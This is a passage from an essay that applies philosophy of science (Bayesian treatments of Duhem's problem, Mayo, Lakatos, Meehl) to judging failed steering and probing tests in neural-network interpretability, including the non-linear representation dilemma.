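Interpretability researchers are in a weaker position than the physicists were, though. For any mass, the standard theory of particle physics predicted how a Higgs boson would be produced and decay. No comparable theory predicts how far the output should move when researchers steer along a direction the model uses. They have to estimate this from controls, and for each control they have to ask whether it is similar enough to the case they are testing.

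### Putting numbers on the blame

A null result counts more heavily against the core claim when the auxiliaries are well tested. Bayesian philosophers try to calculate how much more by assigning probabilities to H and A before the test and using Bayes' theorem to update both afterwards. Jon Dorling introduced this treatment of Duhem's problem in 1979, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach took it up in their defence of Bayesian reasoning. Gershman (2019) later used the same framework to discuss ad hoc auxiliary hypotheses. These can lead to discoveries, as with Neptune, though psychologists tend to see them as a flaw in human reasoning.

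Here is how the calculation works for a steering test. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose H and A are independent, and that P(H), the probability of the core claim before the test, is 0.7. If H and A are both true, the chance of a null result is 0.05. Otherwise it is 0.9, which leaves some room for steering to move the output for an unrelated reason. Bayes' theorem gives

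P(H | null) = P(H) × [0.05 P(A) + 0.9 (1 − P(A))] / [0.05 P(H)P(A) + 0.9 (1 − P(H)P(A))].

If nobody has checked the auxiliaries and P(A) is 0.5, this comes to 0.3325 / 0.6025, or about 0.55. The core claim has lost some credibility but is still more likely true than false. If a positive control has already raised P(A) to 0.95, the same null result gives 0.06475 / 0.33475, or about 0.19. The null result counts heavily against the auxiliaries in the first case, where it lowers their probability from 0.5 to 0.25. In the second case, their probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.87.

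Raising P(A) from 0.5 to 0.95 takes a very good control. The odds must go from even to 19 to 1, so the control must be 19 times as likely to succeed if the auxiliaries hold as if they don't. P(A) is also the probability that all six auxiliaries hold at once. If they are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, P(A) is only 0.53. For P(A) to reach 0.95, each would need a probability of about 0.99. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident of every assumption in a steering test and still have little reason to abandon the core claim when the test fails.

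A positive result depends much less on the auxiliaries, so doubts about them can save a claim from a failed test while barely weakening the support from a successful one. With the same numbers, a successful steering test raises the probability of H to 0.92 if P(A) is 0.5 and to 0.95 if P(A) is 0.95. Both values are high because an effect is assumed to have only a 10% chance unless both H and A are true. That assumption is generous to H when the vector may also encode something else (a failure of A2).

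Dethier offers a simpler formula, in which r means that the tool is reliable, h is the hypothesis and d is the data:

P(h | d) = P(r) P(h | d, r) + P(¬r) P(h).

The formula correctly assumes that a broken instrument provides no information, so the hypothesis keeps its original probability if the tool is unreliable. But it weights the two possibilities, that the tool is reliable and that it isn't, by how likely each seemed before the test. A null result is itself evidence that something was wrong with the tool, so the weights should change after the test. Because they don't, the formula gives 0.41 instead of 0.55 in the steering example with P(A) = 0.5.

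Dorling's own example concerned the Moon, whose motion was speeding up at a rate that disagreed with calculations from Newton's theory. He gave the theory, T, a prior probability of 0.9, and gave the auxiliary assumption, A, that tidal friction was too weak to matter, a prior of 0.6. He supposed that the observed rate was 50 times as likely if A was false as it was if A was true and T false. With these figures, the probability of T falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

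The factor of 50 does a lot of work here, and it is difficult to justify. In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a way to do without it. He considered only what people learn from discovering that H and A are not both true, and ignored anything else the observation might reveal. If H and A are independent, the probability of H then becomes

P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H)P(A)).

This requires only the two prior probabilities. In the steering example it gives 0.54 and 0.10, compared with 0.55 and 0.19 from the full calculation. Applied to Dorling's priors, it gives 0.78 for Newton's theory and 0.13 for the auxiliary. The auxiliary still loses more probability than the theory, but 0.13 is much higher than Dorling's 0.003.

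Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that this idealisation is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. Strevens rejected the criticism. The steering example suggests that the simplification matters in practice. The formula holds only if a null result is impossible when H and A are both true, and equally likely in every other case. Real steering tests can easily violate the first condition, because a small sample or a crude parser might miss a real effect. They can also violate the second. A null result is close to certain if the code never applied the edit, but less so if the core claim is false, because the vector might still change the output through some other feature.

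### Who chooses the priors?

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects to Dorling's analysis because the person defending the claim also chooses the probabilities. If scientists swap the probabilities of T and A, the same calculation puts the blame on Newton's theory instead of the auxiliary. She argues that Dorling showed how a scientist with certain beliefs would assign the blame, but gave no reason to think those beliefs were justified. She also doubts that anyone can say how strongly they would have expected an observation before they knew about it.

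The steering example is sensitive in the same way. This table gives the probability of the core claim after the same null result, for researchers who start with different views:

| P(H) before the test | P(H) after, if P(A) = 0.5 | P(H) after, if P(A) = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

An enthusiast who gives the claim a probability of 0.9 and distrusts the auxiliary assumptions still gives it 0.83 after the test fails, while a sceptic who starts at 0.3 and trusts those assumptions drops to 0.04. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which of them started with the right probabilities.

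It does, however, make a late change of mind easier to spot. A researcher who starts with P(H) = 0.7 and P(A) = 0.5 should expect a null result with probability 0.60. So someone who says after a failed test that the auxiliaries were always doubtful is also saying that the test was more likely to fail than to succeed. If their proposal or preregistration predicted success, they probably lowered P(A) because of the result. The calculation already includes that adjustment, so making it again would count the same evidence twice. Writing down the probabilities before the test would prevent this, although it wouldn't make them correct.

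Mayo would rather leave such probabilities out. She relies instead on severe tests, which a claim would very probably fail if it were false. On her account, scientists can blame a failed prediction on the main theory only if they can rule out an error in the auxiliaries, and they can do so only if the auxiliaries have passed severe tests of their own. In Dorling's example the evidence for the auxiliary was modest, so scientists had no grounds to blame Newton's theory. But they had no grounds to declare the auxiliary false either, because blaming tidal friction required positive evidence that it was responsible. She therefore considers the figure of 0.003 unwarranted.

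This distinction helps in judging attempts to rescue a claim after a failed test. As long as nobody has properly checked the choice of layer, the possibility that it was wrong is a reason not to reject the core claim. But saying that the steering failed because the layer was wrong is itself a claim about the network, and it needs a test that it could fail, such as steering at other layers. By Mayo's standard, the triage study neither refuted the claim that Qwen uses the hazard information nor established any of its own explanations for the failures.

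Mayo's approach handles partial evidence less well than the Bayesian one. Researchers often have some evidence for an auxiliary they have not tested severely, and a probability can reflect it. Her rule also lets a researcher keep the core claim indefinitely by never testing the auxiliaries. Mayo could answer that a claim protected this way has not itself passed a severe test, so nobody has good grounds to accept it. That is fair, but a research group can keep a claim in that state for years. For this reason, the philosopher Imre Lakatos judged rescues over time, by whether they led to new predictions that came true.

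## Lakatos's test: when a rescue is legitimate and when it makes a claim unfalsifiable

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that scientists should give it up once they make such an observation. By that standard, astronomers should have given up Newton's theory over Mercury's orbit, decades before Einstein offered a better one. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher and Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought they were right to keep it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). He wanted a rule that would allow some rescues but not all.

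### Research programmes

Lakatos judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than a single theory. The theories in a programme share a hard core of claims that the researchers have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number, masses and positions of the planets, surrounds the hard core.

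When a prediction fails, researchers following the programme's negative heuristic change the belt and leave the hard core alone. The programme's positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for making those changes. If a planet strays from its calculated path, for instance, a Newtonian looks for another body that might be pulling on it.

A group that studies steering might treat the linear representation hypothesis as its hard core. Its choices of layer, vector and strength would belong to the protective belt, and it might plan to try an SAE feature whenever a difference of means fails. The claim that a model uses direction v for urgency could belong to either the core or the belt. If the group puts this claim in the belt, it can drop the claim after a failed test and still believe that networks encode features as directions.

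Alan Musgrave, a philosopher who worked with Lakatos, objected that scientists do not protect a hard core by decree. Some Newtonians did propose changing the law of gravitation. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, suggests that others left it alone because it had a geometrical explanation. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, as light does when it spreads out from a point, and a law with a different exponent would have lost that explanation. Allan also thinks it is hard to say what belongs to a programme's hard core except in hindsight, and offers no solution. This is less of a problem for a single steering test, because researchers can write down the core claim before they start.

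### Two conditions for progress

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, set two conditions for changing a theory after a failure. The new version must predict something that the old one did not, and some of the new predictions must come true. He called a series of changes theoretically progressive if it meets the first condition, empirically progressive if it meets both, and degenerating otherwise. Redefining "represents" after a failed steering test doesn't meet the first condition, because the new claim predicts less than the old one.

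A change can be ad hoc in three ways, which Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, took over from Lakatos in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990):

- It predicts nothing new.
- It makes new predictions, but none of them comes true.
- It has no connection with the programme's central ideas, even if it makes new predictions and they come true.

Neptune and Vulcan show why the second condition matters. Both rescues followed the Newtonian plan of looking for another body, and both predicted something new, a planet that nobody had yet identified. Only the Neptune rescue was empirically progressive, because astronomers never found Vulcan. Nobody could have told the two apart in advance by examining their logic. Lakatos accepted this, and thought that anyone could check the first condition at once by analysing the theory, but that checking the second could take an indefinite time.

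Lakatos also thought that a failed prediction never refutes a theory until a better theory is available. The rival must explain what the old theory got right and predict new facts, some of which come true. In the triage study, a rival to the core claim might be that the probe only picked up vocabulary. That would explain the probe's high score and make the new prediction that the score should collapse if someone rewrites the cases so that hazards and benign messages use the same words. If it did collapse, Lakatos could count the core claim as refuted.

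But requiring a rival theory every time seems too strict. Someone who stops believing that Qwen uses the probed direction doesn't need a full account of what Qwen does instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Lakatos always required a rival, since he seems to have thought people could reasonably give up Marxism without another theory of capitalism.

### Feyerabend's objection: how long to wait

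Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that Lakatos's verdicts have no practical force without a time limit, because a programme that is degenerating now may recover later.

In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. If he was right, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year, but nobody could detect the shift. His defenders could say that it was too small for their instruments, much as an interpretability researcher might say that an output measure was too crude. The defenders were right, but astronomers could not confirm the shift until 1838.

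Later evidence also counted against a verdict from Lakatos's own circle. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme of explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores had risen greatly between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain the rise, and the environmental programme moved ahead.

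Feyerabend turned the objection into a dilemma. A rule that made scientists abandon degenerating programmes would end some that would have recovered, but a rule that let them carry on would hardly differ from having no rule. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists, who could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted that it was degenerating. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that may call people criminals but may not arrest them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the problem as still open.

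The dilemma is less serious for a single rescue in interpretability than for a programme that may last centuries. Astronomers had to wait for better telescopes, whereas researchers who have steered a small open model at one layer can usually steer it at the others with the same code. If they blame a failed test on the choice of layer but haven't tried another layer a year later, a lack of tools doesn't explain the delay. They can also set their own limit by deciding before the first test how many further attempts they will make.

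### What counts as a new prediction

Lakatos first counted a fact as new only if it was unknown and unexpected. This excluded Mercury's orbit, one of the best-known successes of general relativity, because astronomers had known about it long before Einstein explained it. *On Novel Facts* describes how Lakatos then loosened the requirement to let a known fact count if a programme explained it in a new way.

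Elie Zahar proposed a different amendment in 1973, under which a known fact counts as new for a programme if nobody designed the programme to explain it. Lakatos accepted this, and both counted Mercury's orbit in Einstein's favour because Einstein had been working on other problems. But the verdict then depends on biography. In 1907 Einstein wrote to a friend that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravitation, so it was among his aims from early on.

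According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, John Worrall later developed Zahar's idea by considering whether a scientist needed the fact to build the theory, rather than what the scientist had in mind. Einstein may have wanted to explain Mercury's orbit, but general relativity has no adjustable number that he could have set to get the right answer. Worrall thinks that a result scientists use to set an adjustable part of a theory cannot also support the theory's core.

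Suppose steering fails at layer 15, and the researchers then try every layer on the same prompts and get the largest effect at layer 21. On Worrall's view, because they used this result to choose the layer, it supports only the conditional claim that if the model uses the direction, it does so at layer 21. To support the core claim that the model uses the direction, they would need a further result, such as the same effect on new prompts.

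Worrall's rule may be slightly too strict here. If the core claim were false, a large effect at any layer would be unlikely, so finding one is some evidence for the claim. But the researchers must correct for the number of layers they tried, and the simplest way to do that is to test the chosen layer on new prompts.

### Adding an unrelated prediction

A defender can cheat by using an unrelated prediction to meet both of Lakatos's conditions. Suppose researchers respond to a failed test by saying, "The urgency feature is at another layer, and the model writes shorter replies to prompts in capital letters." If the replies are shorter, the amended theory has predicted a new fact and the prediction has come true, but the core claim has no more support than before.

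Lakatos excluded such additions by requiring that a change come from the programme's own plan, so he counted an unconnected change as ad hoc even when its predictions succeeded. But people can disagree about whether a change is connected. A more precise check is to delete the core claim and see whether the new prediction still follows. The prediction about capital letters still follows without the claim about urgency, so its success is not evidence for that claim.

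Deleting the core claim also exposes additions that only look relevant. Researchers might say that the feature is at another layer and predict that a probe will find it at layer 20. The probe could succeed whether or not the model uses the feature, so its success wouldn't confirm that the model does.

### Meehl's rule: a record of risky successes

Meehl argued that most theories do not deserve the effort of a rescue. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* he allows the defence Lakatos described only for a theory with "money in the bank", meaning a record of successful predictions that would have been very unlikely if the theory were false. He called such a success a "damn strange coincidence". A theory gains almost no support from correctly predicting that it will rain next April. It gains a good deal if it correctly predicts the five days on which it will rain, and more if it also predicts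 the amount for each day.

Newton's theory had this kind of record. Edmond Halley had used it to predict a comet's return, and the comet came back. Serious Science recounts that when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers looked for a mistaken assumption because the theory had been confirmed so often. The same record justified the search for Vulcan. By Meehl's rule, a theory with such a record is worth defending, but it can still be wrong.

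Most predictions in psychology are much less risky. Psychologists usually predict only that two things are related, and Meehl thought that in psychology nearly everything is related to nearly everything else. When researchers gave a 550-item questionnaire to thousands of people, men and women differed significantly on 507 items, though fewer than a tenth of the items had been written with sex differences in mind. A theory that predicts some difference between men and women will therefore usually succeed, whether or not it is true.

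Steering has a similar problem. In the triage study, many of Steerling's verdicts changed even when the steered concepts were random, so a prediction that steering will change some verdicts would probably come true for almost any vector. Meehl recommended comparing the width of a prediction with the range of possible outcomes. Suppose a model recommends emergency care for 10% of non-urgent cases. Steering could lower that rate by up to 10 points or raise it by up to 90. The prediction that it will rise covers 90% of the range, whereas the prediction that it will rise by 20 to 30 points covers 10%. If the rate then rises by 34 points, Meehl would give the precise prediction more credit than the vague one, even though only the vague one succeeded, because the precise one missed by just 4% of the range.

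One objection is that the rule is hard on new theories, which have no track record. Meehl would presumably answer that researchers can keep testing a new theory without going to great lengths to save it. In interpretability, it is harder to decide which claim's record counts. Arditi and colleagues' success with refusal is good evidence that a model can use a single direction for something. It gives some support to the linear representation hypothesis, but very little to a claim about urgency in another model. If the urgency claim fails its first test, it has no record of its own to justify a rescue.

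Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, describes what happens when researchers defend weak theories. At first they are enthusiastic and run many studies, but the results are mixed and they add more and more ad hoc explanations. Eventually they lose interest without anyone having shown that the theory is false, so they learn little from the failures.

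### Three questions to ask of a rescue

Lakatos and Meehl mostly had large theories in mind, but for a single rescue their ideas reduce to three questions. Does the rescue rule out any result? Has anyone checked it independently of the failure it explains? Would the researchers have raised it if the test had succeeded?

Suppose researchers steer a 30-layer model at layer 15 along a direction for urgency. The model recommends emergency care for 10% of non-urgent cases, the same rate as before steering. The researchers reply that the urgency feature is at another layer.

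They could leave it at that, or they could say that the model uses the direction at layers 19 to 22, because patching activations there changed its verdicts on a different set of prompts. They could then predict that on 200 new cases, steering at layer 20 will raise the rate to at least 30%, while steering at layer 5 will leave it below 15%.

| Question | "At another layer" | "At layers 19 to 22" |
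|---|---|---|
| Does it rule out any result? | Only failure at every other layer, and not even that if the strength and method may change too | A rate below 30% at layer 20, or of 15% or more at layer 5 |
| Has anyone checked it independently? | No, the failed test is the only evidence for it | Yes, by patching on other prompts |
| Would the researchers have raised it after a success? | No | Probably not, but the patching evidence does not depend on how the test came out |

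The third question needs care, because a rescue can be good even if only a failure prompted it. Astronomers posited Neptune only because Uranus strayed from its calculated path. Researchers can also honestly ignore the choice of layer after a success, since a genuine success at layer 15 shows that layer 15 works.

The question is more useful when the alleged fault would also undermine a success. Suppose researchers blame a null result on altered activations that were too unlike ordinary ones. If the same activations had produced an effect, it might have been an artefact, and the researchers should have been equally worried. The same goes for a faulty parser. Meehl noticed a version of this in psychology, where most papers didn't mention statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), but authors were tempted to bring it up to explain non-significant results.

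Meehl also warned against gerrymandering, which here means applying a new assumption only where it helps. If researchers say the model uses urgency at layers 19 to 22 because it forms its verdicts there, the same should hold for other verdicts it forms at those layers. If they exempt those verdicts, they need a reason independent of the results they want to explain.

One of the triage study's explanations, that several independent factors are involved, does badly on the first question until someone specifies how many there are. Without a number, a defender could respond to a failure of steering along ten directions by proposing an eleventh.

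### How testable rescues can add up to nothing

A rescue can pass all three questions and still be part of a series that never puts the core claim at risk. Lakatos illustrated this with an invented story in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). A physicist finds that a small planet does not follow the path calculated from Newton's theory, and suggests that an unknown planet is pulling on it. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and see no such planet. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it, but a satellite finds no cloud. Next, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but another satellite finds no field. Either the physicist then proposes another explanation or everyone forgets about the matter.

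Each suggestion in the story is testable, and people spend a lot of money testing it. Finding the planet, the cloud or the field would have counted as a triumph for Newton's theory, but the failure to find it counts only against the latest suggestion.

The same thing can happen quickly in interpretability because there are so many settings to change. Suppose researchers may try any of 30 layers, 4 strengths, 3 token positions and 5 methods of computing the vector after the first test fails. That gives

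30 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,800 settings.

"It will work at layer 20, strength 8, on the last token, with a difference of means" is as testable as anyone could wish. But if it fails, 1,799 settings remain. Suppose the core claim starts with a probability of 0.7, and that if it is true exactly one setting works, with each equally likely to be the one. Suppose also that the tests make no errors. After n failures, the probability of the core claim is

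0.7(1 − n/1,800) / [0.7(1 − n/1,800) + 0.3].

One failed test lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.7 to 0.6999. After 900 failures in a row it is still 0.54, so a defender could still think the claim more likely true than false.

Real tests make errors, so a search can also appear to succeed when the core claim is false. If each of the 1,800 settings has a 1% chance of appearing to work in that case, the researchers should expect 1,800 × 0.01 = 18 false successes. If the settings are independent, the chance of getting none is 0.99 to the power of 1,800, or roughly 1 in 72 million. In practice neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. This doesn't change the expected number, but it makes false successes more likely to cluster, and a cluster at layers 19 to 22 would look quite convincing.

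So success is nearly guaranteed, and the failures count for almost nothing against the claim. The researchers may not notice the problem, particularly if they stop at the first success and report only that setting.

Two remedies take fairly little work. One is to repeat any apparent success on new cases. If the core claim is false and 18 settings that passed the first test are retested at the same error rate, an average of 0.18 will pass again. The other is to say in advance how many settings should work. A direction that the model really uses would probably have some effect at several neighbouring layers and at more than one strength. If the researchers commit to a figure of 1 in 10, then 20 failures at randomly chosen settings lower the probability of the core claim from 0.7 to about 0.22.

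### Unfalsifiable claims and stubborn claimants

From here on, "unfalsifiable" means that no results anyone could collect would contradict a claim, even when its auxiliary assumptions are written out with it. The claim that at least one of the 1,800 settings will work is falsifiable because all of them might fail, though it is weak because chance alone would almost certainly make it appear true. "The model uses some direction for urgency, and some method will reveal it" is unfalsifiable because, however many methods fail, one that nobody has invented yet might work.

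A claim is unfalsifiable because of how it is worded. A researcher might be willing to admit being wrong and still have made a claim that no result could contradict. Rewriting the claim with limits on the layers, strengths and methods fixes this.

A researcher can also make a falsifiable claim and refuse to accept that it has failed. Suppose a researcher predicts that steering at layer 20 will raise the rate of emergency recommendations to at least 30%, and the rate stays at 10%. The original prediction has failed, even if the researcher then says that layer 20 was only a suggestion. Rewording the claim won't help, because it was already precise. Publishing the prediction and its conditions before the test, or having another group run the test, would help more.

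An example in Lakatos and Musgrave shows how people confuse a specific version of a theory with its hard core. Popper had said both that Marxism was irrefutable and that it had been refuted. Lakatos pointed out that the two verdicts applied to different things. A particular version of Marxism, with its auxiliary assumptions stated, had made predictions that failed, but nobody could refute the hard core that Marxists carried from one version to the next. Similarly, a critic can say that a specific claim about layer 20 has failed without having to prove that no direction for urgency exists anywhere in the network.

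## Proofs, small networks and the nonlinearity explanation

When researchers cannot find a direction for urgency, they may say that the network represents urgency, but not linearly, so linear probes and steering vectors were bound to miss it. They are then rejecting A3, the premise that adding αv changes the property. Sometimes this explanation is correct. For example, no linear readout can fully recover either of the two features that Shi and colleagues stored in a single number. But "not linearly" covers every other arrangement of numbers, and if defenders may appeal to all of them, it is hard to see what result could count against the claim.

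### What a strong enough probe can find

This worry first arose with probes. Many researchers had begun using probes with hidden layers, partly because a network might encode useful properties nonlinearly. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to measure how much of such a probe's accuracy came from the probe itself.

They took activations from ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

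In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the second. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real labels, so a nonlinear probe can be reasonably selective if it is small.

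Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a simpler one. The extra 3.3 points could just as well have come from memorising as from reading a nonlinear encoding, because the probe with the hidden layer also scored 93.0% on the control task.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that Hewitt and Liang were penalising good probes. If the aim is to measure how much information an activation carries about a property, then the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Write T for the property, S for the sentence and R for the activations. The information that R carries about T is

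I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. Their main argument then takes three steps:

- A network computes R from S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S).
- If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle work back from R to S, so I(T; S) is at most I(T; R).
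- The two quantities are therefore equal.

On this argument, the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. So do those of an untrained network, as long as it gives different sentences different activations. An encrypted letter also contains all the information in the original, but nobody would say that it represents the letter's meaning in any useful sense. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, though they admit that nobody has a good definition of ease.

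Their own experiments show why ease matters. In six of eleven languages, they estimated that BERT carried no more information about parts of speech than word vectors that do not depend on context. By their argument, BERT cannot actually carry less information than those vectors, so the negative estimates of the difference reflect the limits of their probes and data.

This is a serious problem for the nonlinearity explanation. If "the feature is there" means only that some function of the activations gives the right answer, it is true of almost any network and any property that the input determines. It would be true of urgency even in a network that had never learned anything about urgency.

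Researchers have since found ways to limit the probe. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores probes by how compactly they can describe the labels, which penalizes complex probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to check whether its probes detect more than an activation's position in a chain of reasoning, and all 50 of its main probes passed.

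Some researchers have also tested the nonlinearity explanation directly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that linear probes read certain properties poorly from small networks trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. If the networks had stored those properties nonlinearly, a probe with a hidden layer should have done better. It generally did worse, scoring 0.525 in one case where the linear probe had scored 0.560. A larger probe might still succeed, but these results count against the idea that the properties were stored in a nonlinear form that the hidden-layer probe could read.

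### Matching a network to an algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same problem arises with patching, even though patching, unlike probing, tests what the network uses.

They study a more general form of Geiger and colleagues' patching test. Researchers propose an algorithm with named intermediate variables, such as "i + j", and ask whether the network implements it. A variable may not sit in a single unit, so they first apply an alignment map, φ. This is a reversible function that turns a layer's activation into a new list of the same length, in which certain entries stand for the variable. The test then runs as follows:

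1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply φ to both activations.
2. Replace the base input's entries for the variable with those from the source input.
3. Apply the inverse of φ to get an ordinary activation back, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

The share of matches is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Researchers usually train φ to maximize it, then measure it on new examples.

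The adding network described earlier, whose hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, shows how much the map φ can do. Patching its first unit had no effect, which was the correct result. Suppose φ now turns the units (h₁, h₂, h₃) into (h₂ − h₃, h₃, h₁), and we treat the first entry as "i + j". The input (1, 2, 3) gives hidden units (3, 6, 3), which φ turns into (3, 3, 3). The input (4, 5, 6) gives (9, 15, 6), which becomes (9, 6, 9). Swapping the first entry into the base run gives (9, 3, 3), and reversing φ gives the hidden units (3, 12, 3).

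The network returns its middle unit, so the output is now 12, which is what adding k to the new i + j would give. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%. Yet the network hasn't changed, and none of its later steps adds k. The addition happens in the inverse of φ, which has to add the first two entries to compute h₂.

This map is linear but not a rotation, which would preserve lengths and angles. A short calculation shows that no rotation can pass this test perfectly. So allowing even a somewhat wider range of maps can turn a correct failure into a false success.

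### The theorem and its assumptions

Méloux and colleagues had found many explanations for the same small network while using quite restricted ways of matching. Sutter and colleagues removed the restrictions and proved that, under five assumptions, an alignment map with perfect accuracy always exists:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
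- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. Because of the last assumption, the common summary, "any network matches any algorithm", is a little too broad. The theorem shows that a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task that fits inside it.

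The proof constructs a map, φ, that gives every input its own number and writes that number in every entry of the list. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than texts. After a swap, some entries hold the source input's number and the others hold the base input's. No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so the inverse of φ can send it anywhere without changing the network's normal behaviour. The mixture also identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer. The inverse then sends the mixture to an activation that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

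Such a map is an extreme case of overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that it could be learned from data or would work on new inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the result matters in practice.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. Changing that variable should change the answer to the other name.

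With an eight-layer nonlinear map, accuracy was 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network gets the answers right. But the test measures accuracy on patched runs, and a flexible map can learn to patch in whatever activation makes the model output the right name.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but the eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. So training seems to let simpler maps extract the variable. The researchers say they are inclined to read this as support for linear encoding in this case,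 but they cannot justify the inference formally.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is logically the same as "b and (a or c)". The researchers trained one network to go through the intermediate steps of the first formula. At the layer where they had trained those steps in, rotations matched the first formula perfectly and the second only about 75% of the time, but nonlinear maps almost erased the difference. When they trained a network on the second formula, rotations again picked out the right one, while nonlinear maps matched both perfectly. In these cases, the more powerful nonlinear maps were worse at showing which formula the network had been trained to follow.

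However, real maps can fail. In a task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map could fit that algorithm on 1,000 training examples but not on 1.28 million, which suggests that the map was too small. Someone defending the algorithm could always respond to such a failure by trying a bigger map.

The most encouraging result came when Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that were not in its training prompts. In the main experiment, the training and test prompts were different but used the same names. With new names, the match with the untrained 410-million-parameter model disappeared, while the nonlinear map still scored 100% on the trained model and the rotation scored reasonably well. This is only one task, but it suggests that testing on new names can reveal when a map has reached a perfect score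 by memorising.

### What a limit fixed in advance restores

If the claim that a model uses urgency "in some nonlinear form" allows any form at all, the theorem guarantees a perfect match for any network that meets its assumptions. A successful test then adds nothing to the observation that the network gives the right answers, and a failed test shows only that the search for a map was not good enough. So by the standard set out earlier, the rescue rules out no result.

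Limiting the map before the test makes failure possible again. Researchers might commit to a two-layer map of a stated size, trained on half the symptoms in their cases. They could predict that it will score at least 90% on the other symptoms, and below 60% on an untrained copy of the model. Either part of the prediction could fail, so success on both would be evidence that training produced something the map can find. If the researchers enlarged the map after a failure, they would be testing a new claim and would need new cases.

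If a network uses a complicated code, a test restricted to rotations will miss it. A failure therefore counts against the claim that the network uses the feature in a form that rotations can find, but the network may still use it in another form. Sutter and colleagues offer no general way to choose such a limit, and advise researchers to decide case by case.

Keeping the map linear doesn't solve everything either. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable researchers were looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations were less prone to this, but they failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

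According to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), three further restrictions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Researchers can give each variable a separate set of units, penalise maps that assume away real causal influences, and patch several variables at once.

### Othello and the wrong labels

The best-known test of the nonlinearity explanation began with a network trained on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. The network still learned to predict legal moves, with an error rate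 of 0.01%, compared with 93% before training.

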